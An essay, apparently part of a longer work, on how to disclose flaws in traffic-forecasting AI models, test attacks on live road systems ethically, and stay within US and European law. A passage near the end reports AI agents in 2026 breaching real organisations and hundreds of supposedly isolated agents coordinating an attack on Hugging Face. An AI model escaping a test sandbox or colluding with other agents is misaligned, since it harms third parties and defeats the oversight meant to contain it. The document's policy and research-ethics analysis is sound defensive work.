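Ordinary security work can handle a weakness that many products share. CISA, for example, used one advisory to cover the radio protocol that leaves American freight trains open to false brake commands, even though several manufacturers' products use it. But the railway industry has the authority to replace that protocol. Nobody has similar authority over GraphWaveNet or over gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by adjusting their settings in small steps to reduce error.

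Whoever receives the report then has to confirm the flaw. This is harder for a forecast than for a login page that lets strangers in, because forecasts are always slightly wrong. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss a few emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Similarly, a city can do little with a report that a single traffic forecast was off by 15 mph.

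Without a limit on how far false readings may raise a forecasting model's error, an operator can't judge a report of a flaw or tell whether a fix worked. Spring and colleagues suggest that missing a set tolerance could count as a breach of security policy. On the Bay Area data, the error under attack was about 6.15 for the undefended model and 2.45 after adversarial training. That training fixed the flaw if the limit is 3, but the model is still vulnerable if the limit is 2.2.

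Retraining a model is also a less definite fix than patching software. Retraining on attacked inputs reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. A forecasting model has to be retrained again as traffic changes, and a later version could lose some of the protection. If the model runs on a company's own servers, outsiders may not know which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce the problem once the company has changed the model.

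It is also hard to warn the other users. With ordinary software, a scanning program can read the version number on each machine and look it up in the CVE catalogue of known flaws. No list shows which products use which learning algorithms, and Spring and colleagues expect some vendors to refuse to say because they consider the choice a trade secret. A city that buys its forecasts may not know what kind of model produces them. Without such a list, nobody can tell when the last vulnerable copy has gone out of use.

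A disclosure deadline of 45 or 90 days loses much of its purpose because there may be nobody to pressure. The delay is still useful if operators have been told about the flaw and can use the time to add other protections.

Severity scores don't help much either. Spring and colleagues scored the general weakness of models trained by gradient descent, using the standard rule of assuming a reasonable worst case. Such models help to steer cars, so the worst case includes a crash, and the weakness scored 10, the maximum. The flaw in the SWARCO signal controller also scored 10. An engineer who sorted her work by score would give the same priority to a flaw in her own equipment and a general property of neural networks. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

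### Treating the weakness as a vulnerability

The first serious attempt to fit such a weakness into the existing system came from a coordinator. On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent. (A classifier sorts its inputs into categories, such as spam and genuine email.) An attacker who can influence the inputs can make such a model give a wrong label of her choice. In simplified form, she can take an input x and find an altered version x′ such that

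x′ differs from x by less than ε, but f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f is the trained model and f(x) is the label it gives.

This definition doesn't cover forecasting models, which produce speeds rather than labels. The formula can't be reused unchanged, because almost any change to a reading moves the forecast a little, and nobody would call a shift from 50 mph to 50.1 mph a vulnerability. The definition would need a tolerance τ, so that an attack counts only if it moves the forecast by more than τ. An operator needs the same number to confirm a report.

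CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note doesn't concern any particular product. It knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary protections around the model and adversarial training, but warned that adversarial training gives no guarantee. It also warned that processing the data before they reach the model doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the processing. This is another reason to be cautious about MDRC, which reconstructs suspect traffic readings.

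Three of the note's four authors also worked on the paper by Spring and colleagues on what would happen if weaknesses of this kind received CVE numbers. Many organisations plan their security work around those numbers, so a weakness without one may never appear on an engineer's to-do list. When US government rules require agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

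Spring and colleagues thought VU#425163 deserved a number under a literal reading of the rules. The rules give a single number to a shared design if there is no secure way to use it, and nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent. Several CERT/CC analysts disagreed, and the paper doesn't settle the matter. They preferred to list it as a type of weakness, as security specialists do with "buffer overflow", a type of programming mistake for which only particular cases get numbers. Many organisations must fix every numbered flaw promptly, and this one would have stayed open indefinitely.

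Spring and colleagues also considered numbering individual trained models. Their example was a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely available programs for detecting people in video. A number for a particular model allows more specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a T-shirt. They expected to assign no more than several hundred of these numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2019. However, researchers might stop sharing their models if a number seemed to discredit their work.

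This approach suits image recognition better than traffic forecasting. Many people download the same trained detector, so one entry can reach all of them, but a forecasting model has to be trained for the sensors and roads of its own region. An entry for the copy of GraphWaveNet that Liu and colleagues trained would identify a model that probably no road agency runs, and a city with its own version might reasonably conclude that the warning didn't apply.

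The existing system works better when the model is part of a product. In 2019, a flaw in Apple's Face ID received a CVE number. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models" but released no details. Cattell and colleagues describe another case from the same year, in an email-security product made by Proofpoint. The remedy was to limit the information the product gave out, because that information could have helped an attacker build a copy of its model. In both cases, the product had an owner who could act on the flaw. A forecasting service run by a single company could also fit the procedure, even if the company could only reduce the weakness.

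### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. The developer would publish the purpose and limits in an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how well it should perform. If people commonly used the model for something the developer hadn't foreseen, the card would expand to include that use. Software would check reports where possible, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

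For a forecasting model, the card could state the largest acceptable error when a tenth of the sensors send false readings. A researcher could then test the claim, and the vendor couldn't dismiss a bad result as an ordinary forecasting mistake. Cattell and colleagues worry that a vendor can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't verify. The proposal's weakness is that the vendor writes the card and could omit the limit for false readings. A city could address this by putting the limit in its purchasing contract.

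Other proposals concern who would handle the reports. *Building Trust* (2024) recommends a neutral body to confirm safety problems in models and give each problem a number, much as the CVE programme does for software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that distribute reports by subject. A company could subscribe to every report about a model it uses, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity. A road agency might subscribe to reports about traffic forecasting and receive warnings without telling anyone which systems it runs.

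The most practical attempt so far is *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and others to widen the reporting of AI flaws. It compares twelve existing reporting systems. Four accept reports only about the company's own products, and eight, including those of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, accept reports about any system. The forms range from 7 questions to 53. Only three systems allow anonymous reports, an option that might matter to a researcher who fears a lawyer's letter like the one Andrew Lemon received.

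FLARE-AI is also the name of the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built. The reporter answers at least six questions, and the tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read. She can keep the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases simultaneously. By June 2026, a demonstration version was online and several organisations had promised to connect to it. The team had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

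The tool solves only part of the problem for traffic, because it can find the developer of a model that the reporter names but not the cities that have trained their own version of a published design. Longpre and colleagues designed it mainly for general-purpose AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of which was a road agency or a signal manufacturer. CISA would probably be the most useful recipient of a report of a flaw in a traffic system, because it already deals with critical infrastructure.

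By mid-2026, researchers had more places to send a report about an AI system, but there was little sign of a working routine for reporting. One public catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, has been open to contributions for several years. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities on the database's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and says the database covers weaknesses that arise during development. It doesn't yet cover models in use, which are the ones a city would need to know about. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" the reporting of software flaws.

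### What researchers do in practice

Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers who attack models work by "zero notification", publishing without warning those who develop or use the algorithm. A 2025 survey by Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, suggests that this hadn't changed much. It examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing systems.

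None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure. About 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work, and 41 papers did not discuss ethics. Roughly 64% released code, while for the rest the code was missing or the link led to nothing usable. Full disclosure without warning seems to have been the normal practice in this field, often with no stated reason.

The count of zero may be too low, because Lent and colleagues searched each paper for words such as "disclose" and "contact" and would have missed a team that warned a company but didn't mention it. Many of the papers also attacked older, freely available models such as BERT, where it is less obvious whom to warn. Lent and colleagues reply that Google still distributes BERT, and that papers on OpenAI's models didn't mention a warning either.

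The survey covers language systems, not traffic. But in four of the five traffic attacks described earlier, the researchers don't mention any operator taking part. The reason may be similar in both fields. Someone who downloads a model and attacks it on her own computer doesn't need anyone's permission, and may never think of the model as belonging to anyone.

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to state in the paper that they did so. For a freely available model, they suggest writing to its developers or posting a notice on the site that hosts it. They admit that this becomes harder as studies cover more models. A program can attack fifty models overnight, but someone still has to write to each owner and answer their questions.

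They also count missing code as a failure because defenders are short of time, which puts them closer to favoring publication than withholding. However, they don't recommend releasing code every time. A researcher who decides her code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

### Review at conferences

Conferences can ask about disclosure before they accept a paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced ethics review in 2020. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes how the review worked in 2022, the year the conference accepted the paper by Liu and colleagues on attacking traffic-forecasting models. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for examination by one or more of 128 volunteers with experience in AI ethics.

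Reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main programme. In 115 cases they didn't say what kind of problem they had seen, so the organisers had to check those papers by hand. They found no apparent issue in 103, so about a quarter of all the flags were false alarms. This happened partly because the form gave reviewers no space to explain their concern.

The organisers also searched for sensitive subjects, such as surveillance and facial recognition, to find problems that reviewers had missed. That search would probably not have found an attack on traffic forecasts. The categories on the form covered privacy and security, harmful applications and responsible research practice, but none dealt specifically with whether the researchers had warned anyone, so a reviewer who knew nothing about coordinated disclosure had no prompt to ask about it.

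Ethics reviewers also had limited power. Luccioni and colleagues write that they meant the process to inform researchers, not punish them. In the separate programme for datasets, they confirmed ethical problems in 31 papers and thought four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but others made the final decision. NeurIPS may have changed these arrangements in the several years since. Reviewers' power is also limited because researchers often put papers online before review, which any conference would find hard to prevent.

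Peer review can also create a disclosure problem. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma in which a reviewer who works for a software company receives an anonymous paper describing a severe flaw in her employer's product. Telling her employer would break the review's confidentiality, but staying silent would leave users at risk until the paper comes out. An engineer from a navigation company could face the same choice over a paper on traffic forecasts. Researchers can prevent this by warning the company before they submit.

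### What a forecasting researcher could do

Suppose a researcher has built an attack like the one on GraphWaveNet, using a published design and archived readings from California. She doesn't know whether anyone relies on such a model. Caltrans, which collected some of the readings, is the only public body she can identify without guessing, so she could ask whether it or its suppliers use anything similar. She could also write to the model's designers, whoever maintains its code and a few companies that sell traffic forecasts. She could try CERT/CC and CISA, though CERT/CC might reject her report if she can't name a product.

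This would take her perhaps a day, and she might get no replies. If she writes when she submits the paper to a conference, 60 to 90 days' notice need not delay conference publication, because peer review often takes longer. She would only have to hold off posting it online herself.

Her letter should help the recipient decide whether the attack matters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Securing AI* that many published attacks on trained models tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as gaining access, noisy data and extra sensors that measure the same thing. It concludes that people who disclose attacks should try harder to provide working ones. She could therefore test her attack against a simple check that compares neighbouring sensors, and report how much of the damage remains. She could also offer the working attack privately to any company that wants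 to try it on its own model.

Deciding what to leave out of the paper is harder. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers work harder on defensive tools and publish those rather than the attack. This is difficult with adversarial training, because the code for the defence includes most of an attack. The researcher could instead release a model already trained to resist attacks, but a city with different roads couldn't use it.

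She might also consider withholding which sensors are the most influential. That would achieve little if she published her code and used a public archive, since anyone could run the code and recover the list. It would make more sense if an agency had given her current readings that nobody else has. Even then the protection would be modest, because attacking randomly chosen sensors did nearly as much damage in the Bay Area. She should leave out how to get into an agency's data feed, since she can show that the model is weak without it.

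If nobody reports using such a model, the researcher has a good case for publishing the method and the code once the notice period ends. The general technique is well known, an attacker would still need access to the sensors, and other researchers need the code to check her results. Silence from a few companies doesn't prove that no city is exposed, so her paper should explain how an operator can check incoming readings and when to stop relying on the forecast.

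If a company replies that it does run such a model, the ordinary disclosure procedure can work with some changes. The researchers and the company would first have to agree on an attack to test against and on the largest acceptable error. They could then agree to publish once the company has added a quick protection, such as comparing neighbouring sensors or falling back on historical averages, instead of waiting for a complete fix. The company would also need to repeat the test each time it retrained the model, even after publication.

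## Whether attacks may be tested on systems in use

A researcher who attacks her own copy of a forecasting model puts nobody else at risk. But she can't learn from this whether an operator's staff would notice the attack, or how the operator has set up its equipment. She would need to test a system in use, and the drivers who depend on it haven't agreed to take part in an experiment.

### The principles researchers work from

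American rules on research ethics come largely from medicine, where researchers usually meet the people they might harm. Computer researchers might harm thousands of people whose names they may never learn. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) adapted the rules to this situation in *The Menlo Report*, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They kept the three principles of the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide for medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth.

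Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and it extends to people the research affects but does not study. Beneficence means working out the likely harms and benefits, then reducing the harms. Justice means spreading the burdens fairly and not singling out a group because it is convenient. The added principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

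Ethics boards have traditionally asked whether a study has human subjects, so they might not review a test on a signal controller. *The Menlo Report* instead bases review on whether a study could harm people, and its examples of risky equipment include the controllers of critical infrastructure.

Researchers can't ask every driver for consent. US rules let an ethics review board waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also tell people afterwards. A company that runs a network can sometimes consent on behalf of its customers.

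People who accept all these principles can still disagree about a particular study. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, trace many such disagreements to two ways of reasoning. One is to add up the benefits and harms of each action and choose the action with the best total. The other is to consider what rights each person has, and not let a large benefit to others excuse a violation. Kohno and colleagues use Immanuel Kant's version of the second, which holds that it is wrong to treat a person solely as a means to someone else's end. They don't recommend either approach over the other, but suggest listing everyone the decision affects and working out the harms, benefits and rights at stake for each.

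### An imagined test at one junction

Suppose a road agency lets a team send false vehicle reports to one junction for ten minutes at three in the morning. Twelve vehicles arrive and each waits an extra 30 seconds, a total delay of six minutes. Suppose also that a real attack would one day delay 1,200 drivers by five minutes each, or 6,000 minutes in total, and that the test raises the chance of preventing it by one percentage point. The test would then prevent an expected 60 minutes of delay, so someone who judges by outcomes would run it.

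In the evening rush hour, the same test might delay 200 drivers by two minutes each, or 400 minutes in all. The team would learn more, but the test would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of preventing the attack by almost seven percentage points.

These sums leave out crashes. A person who dies with 40 years left to live loses about 21 million minutes. If the night test has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, its expected loss rises from 6 minutes to 27, which is still less than the saving. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 216 minutes and the test isn't worth doing. Nobody can estimate the danger of ten minutes at one junction that precisely, so we can't decide by arithmetic alone whether to run the test. Precautions would help most by reducing the risk of a death, which is the largest and least certain part of the expected loss. An engineer at the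 cabinet, ready to go back to the fixed plan, and a phone line to the ambulance dispatcher would both reduce that risk.

Judging the test by rights raises different questions. City engineers change signal timings without asking anyone, so a driver can hardly claim a right to a particular green light. But the engineers do it to move traffic, whereas the team would delay twelve people, and expose them to a small danger, to learn something. On a strict view of rights, no benefit to other drivers could justify that unless the twelve people agreed. Kohno and colleagues mention less strict versions, in which one duty can give way to a more important one. The team could also get everyone's consent by closing the road and using volunteers, but it would then lose the ordinary drivers who were a reason for testing on the street.

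An ethics board that followed *The Menlo Report* would compare the study's risk with the risks people ordinarily face. A slightly longer red light at night would probably count as minimal risk, but a rush-hour traffic jam probably wouldn't. The team might find it harder to show that the study couldn't go ahead without a waiver of informed consent, since it would have to explain why it couldn't run the test on a closed road.

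The agency's permission would help, but it is doubtful that it can replace the drivers' permission. A service provider that consents for its customers has a contract with them, whereas drivers have no contract with the agency. On the other hand, a public agency answers to an elected government and already decides how much risk to accept at its junctions. Testing at three in the morning also raises a question of fairness, because people driving then are often going to or from work. It seems fair to choose that hour to reduce the harm, but it would be unfair to choose it because night workers are unlikely to complain.

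### The Michigan junction

The closest real case is *Green Lights Forever*, a 2014 study by Ghena, Beyer and colleagues at the University of Michigan. A Michigan road agency, which asked to remain anonymous, gave them access to its wireless network, which connected just under 100 traffic signals.

The team's paper on Michigan's traffic lights describes field tests at a single T-junction, where the team changed the lights on command. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014) says that the team hacked into nearly 100 lights, but that is roughly the number the team could have reached.

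Ghena and colleagues don't say what time of day they ran the test, whether anyone held back the traffic, or whether an ethics board had reviewed the plan. They may have taken precautions without reporting them. The hardware monitor in the cabinet limited the danger by preventing conflicting greens. At this junction it would instead have set the lights flashing yellow on the main road and red on the side road. But an attacker can trigger that state remotely, and a technician has to go to the cabinet to end it, so a mistake during the test could have left the junction flashing for some time.

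The team found most of the weaknesses by examining how the agency had set up its equipment. The wireless links had no encryption, devices still had their factory passwords, and the controllers ran old software with a known flaw. The vendor had already fixed the flaw, but its update notes didn't mention the fix, and the team learned of it only by asking. An agency engineer with a checklist could have discovered nearly all of this without changing a light. Changing the lights proved that the weaknesses combined into a working attack, which is harder for a vendor to dismiss. This vendor replied that it had only followed normal industry practice, and blamed the industry's standard for leaving security out.

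In the same month as the study, the US Federal Highway Administration warned state transport departments about it in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014). The advisory says that the paper gives other attackers enough information to repeat the attacks, and it lists precautions that agencies could take immediately, mostly at no cost beyond staff time. The first is never to install a device with its factory password. Eleven years later, intruders used a factory passcode to change the messages at Californian crosswalks, so a national warning evidently doesn't reach or persuade everyone.

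Keeping the location secret protected one agency but gave less protection to the others, because more than 40 states were using such systems, according to MIT Technology Review.

The study looks justified if you judge it by outcomes, since a few light changes at one junction led to a national warning. But the agency might have gained most of that benefit from an inspection alone. If you judge the study by rights, the answer depends largely on whether any drivers were at the junction and what danger they faced, which the paper doesn't report.

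### False cars on real maps

Waze is a navigation app, owned by Google, that estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones and lets them report accidents. In 2014, two students at the Technion, a university in Israel, worked with their advisers to build a program that created fake users and a fake traffic jam on Waze. Gravé-Lazi's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* reports that the jam lasted for hours and made real drivers leave their planned routes. Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"* reports that the advisers told the company how the attack worked, and that a vice president replied that it was looking for ways to prevent such attacks.

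Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues presented *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2015) at a security conference. Their slides quote a critic who thought they had "lost their moral compass" and compared the experiment to blocking a major road. The comparison is exaggerated, because drivers misled by Waze can still use the road. But the critic was right that people lost time to an experiment they knew nothing about, and telling the company afterwards couldn't undo that. It is unclear how many drivers the false jam diverted. At least some of the testing took place on the university's campus, where the team led Waze to record that people drive at 70 km/h.

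A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was much more careful when it tested attacks on Waze for *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015). The researchers had approval from their university's ethics board. They chose remote roads and usually worked between three and five in the morning. They continuously scanned the area for real Waze users, and twice stopped a test because one was near. They believe they didn't affect any Waze user.

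The team also learned things it could only have found out by testing the live service. Waze doesn't publish its method for combining drivers' reports, so the team sent groups of slow and fast false cars down the same road and watched what appeared on the map. Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the larger group rather than taking a simple average. On an empty road, one false car was enough to make a jam appear on the map. A persistent attacker could also keep a false jam there while other cars drove through at normal speed. The team showed this for 50 minutes, using more false cars as the honest drivers.

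Their precautions did not cover people using Google Maps, however. The scan could detect only people who were running Waze, but false accidents and roadworks also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later. Wang and colleagues created false events on more than 50 stretches of road. Probably no Google Maps user saw one, since the roads were empty before dawn, but the scan would have missed anyone who did.

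In one of Kohno and colleagues' scenarios, researchers scan the internet and accidentally crash insulin pumps in hospitals. In a variant, they know that the scan could cause crashes and run it anyway to get a publication, but by luck nothing happens. It seems more sensible to judge researchers by what was likely when they made the decision than by results alone, which would mean that the lucky researchers did nothing wrong. Judged by what was likely, Wang and colleagues did well despite the gap, because they had taken serious steps to make harm unlikely.

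The researchers defended the work mainly by its outcomes, arguing that leaving the weaknesses uninvestigated was riskier than testing them. The most serious weakness let an attacker track individual users, and the researchers tested it on their own vehicles. Waze could have made the traffic experiments safer still by hiding the false events from the public, but asking a company for such help gives it the chance to refuse.

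In 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart carrying 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. This is presumably the cart that Eghtesad and colleagues mention in their paper on detecting false data. The phones reported their true locations, so strictly speaking Weckert sent no false data. The error was in treating 99 slow phones as 99 slow cars. He needed no permission to walk down a street, and he presented the work as art, which doesn't normally require an ethics board's approval. But if the false jam diverted drivers, they lost as much time as they would have in a scientific experiment.

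### People who don't know they are being tested

Some researchers run tests that are mainly experiments on people, without acknowledging it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could slip a vulnerability into Linux, the open-source operating system, by hiding it in a correction that looked useful. They sent such corrections, which they called "hypocrite commits", under false names to the volunteers who maintain the code. They said that they stopped each one before it became part of Linux.

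When the maintainers learned of this in 2021, one of the most senior of them banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Kohno and colleagues write that the researchers and their ethics board did not realise that this was research on people. *The Menlo Report* had warned in 2012 that ethics boards could make this kind of mistake because they often lack the technical knowledge to recognise which computer studies carry a risk.

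If the researchers' account is right, no one's computer became less secure, but the study wasted volunteers' time and damaged their trust in the people who send them code. Someone who judges by outcomes might therefore see a minor harm and a useful warning. The study is much harder to defend in terms of rights, because the researchers deceived people who had no chance to refuse.

A traffic agency that wants to know whether its control room would notice false readings has the same problem, because warning the staff would spoil the test. But the agency's management can approve the test in advance. One senior person in the room can know about it and have the power to stop it, and the researchers can explain it to the other staff afterwards, as *The Menlo Report* recommends for research that involves deception. The Linux researchers could also have asked the project's leaders for permission first.

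### When an isolated test isn't isolated

Researchers can try to avoid these problems by running an attack in a closed environment. In 2026, two AI companies found that their test environments weren't closed. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's AI models had broken into three real organisations during tests with faulty settings. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Some of the tests took place as early as April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July.

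Also in July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

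Neither company had meant to test a live system, so nobody had asked the victims' permission or chosen a quiet hour. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to prepare for unlikely accidents with severe consequences, and to keep a list of people to contact if one happens. These cases are a good reason to take these precautions even for a test that is supposed to stay in the laboratory.

The attacking programs in most traffic studies are far simpler. The one that Irfan and colleagues trained could only add vehicles to a simulated road and could not search for a real one. The danger would be greater if a team let an AI agent devise its own attack on a computer connected to a road agency. A simulated copy of an agency's network, like the one in Georgia, is safest if data can flow into it from the real network but no commands can flow back. Radio equipment needs similar care because its signals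 pass through laboratory walls. In Michigan, the team connected to a roadside radio from more than half a mile away.

### What bench tests and simulations miss

Anyone who can buy the equipment can test it without involving the public. In March 2026, Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, described how someone using the name xssfox had bought parts of a system that lets emergency vehicles request a green light. In a bench test, the receiver accepted a home-made request. People had claimed for some time that a cheap gadget could do this, but nobody had verified it well. The test suggested that the equipment was more selective about signals than the rumours implied, and that some installations would also require a valid vehicle identity, though it couldn't show how many. A reader who said that he installs such systems replied that practice varies between agencies.

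Cesar Cerrudo had the same difficulty with the wireless traffic detectors he studied. He was sure that the ones he had bought were vulnerable, but those on the street might have had different hardware or software. He settled the question with "passive" checks in three cities, which didn't interfere with the traffic. The checks couldn't show how much disruption an attack would cause, which was a large part of his dispute with the vendor and the US authorities. IOActive acknowledges that manual overrides and secondary controls might reduce the disruption.

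Simulations may leave out those other controls. Ben Waterson, a transport researcher at the University of Southampton, told the journalist James Gordon that false sensor data would have a limited impact because real sensors are unreliable and control software already ignores odd readings. If he is right, a simulated controller that accepts every reading will look more vulnerable than a real one. But he gave no figures, and a filter designed to catch broken sensors might not catch false data designed to look normal.

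Researchers also learn little from a simulation about how long people take to respond. In 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles traffic engineers sabotaged several important junctions by changing their red-light timings. Gordon writes that this caused days of congestion, including at the airport, but no accidents. The case is useful evidence about a real city, although the engineers knew its network far better than an outsider would.

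Operators could get some of the same evidence without an experiment. Detectors often fail, and many controllers keep detailed logs. A researcher could compare days when a detector gave false readings with ordinary days, to see how much delay followed and when someone noticed. The comparison would be imperfect because detector failures aren't timed to do the most damage, as an attack could be.

The team could also install a second controller at a working junction. It would receive the real sensor readings with false ones mixed in, but have no connection to the lamps. The team could then see which phases it chose and whether the agency's fault checks raised an alarm, while the original controller ran the junction as usual. The main limitation is that the second controller couldn't reproduce an attack's effect on traffic. In a real attack, a badly timed light changes the queue, which changes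 the next readings. The team could estimate this effect by simulation, starting from the phases the second controller chose.

These substitutes reveal most of what a live test would. Researchers would therefore have a good case for changing the lights on an open road only if they had a specific question that none of the substitutes could answer, the agency's agreement, and someone at the signal cabinet who could stop the test.

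### What the law allows

A researcher with approval from an ethics board can still break the law. In the US, the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program, information, code or a command. Courts have read "computer" broadly enough to cover almost anything with an internet connection. Victims can sue as well as complain to prosecutors.

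Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, asked how the Act would apply to attacks on machine-learning models. They imagined a legitimate customer of an online service, such as image recognition, whose terms forbid reverse engineering and disruption. If she sends an input that makes the model give a wrong answer, she probably doesn't violate the Act, since she hasn't got past any barrier and the service still works. Corrupting the data from which the model learns is probably an offence, because it damages the system. It was unclear whether copying the model by sending it many queries was an offence, because American appeals courts disagreed about whether someone could exceed her authorised access just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

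Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2021 it did. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. The court held that he hadn't exceeded his access by using it for an improper purpose. It left open whether a written policy or contract can limit access, or only a technical barrier such as a password can.

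This helps researchers who query a model, but it may not help someone who deceives a traffic signal. A customer who fools an image-recognition service gets a wrong answer herself, while a false vehicle report puts bad data into a system that other people rely on, which looks more like damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite a case in which an appeals court treated an emergency radio network as a computer and applied the Act to someone who had interfered with it by radio. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about a junction's receiver. A researcher who attacks archived data on her own computer doesn't have this worry, because she isn't accessing anyone else's system.

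In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must design their work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The policy would probably cover someone who quietly checks whether a detector encrypts its messages, but a person who causes a traffic jam at a busy junction to demonstrate a flaw would have trouble meeting the first condition. Because the policy only instructs federal prosecutors, the department can change it, and it doesn't bind the states or stop a company from suing.

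A lawsuit can also delay publication. In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to present weaknesses in the tickets used on Boston's public transport at the DEF CON hacker conference. The transport authority sued them, in *MBTA v. Anderson*, and a judge temporarily forbade them to reveal the details. The conference had already distributed their slides, and the authority put a confidential report by the students into the public court record. Ten days later, a second judge let the order lapse. He thought the Act probably didn't apply, because giving a talk isn't sending a program to a computer.

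The students won the legal argument but missed their conference slot, and the order did little to keep the weaknesses secret. They later agreed to help the authority improve its system. Their case shows that a public operator can be as hostile as the company whose lawyer wrote to Andrew Lemon about a signal controller.

Some European countries have gone further than the US and written protection for researchers into law. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, provided that they do no more than necessary and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent before they publish.

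Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. A researcher must report a flaw immediately and may not disrupt a service or deliberately alter data. She could probably check whether a junction in Lisbon would accept a message from an unknown sender, provided the check didn't affect the junction. Sending a false report to see whether the light changes would probably still be a crime, unless the city had agreed.
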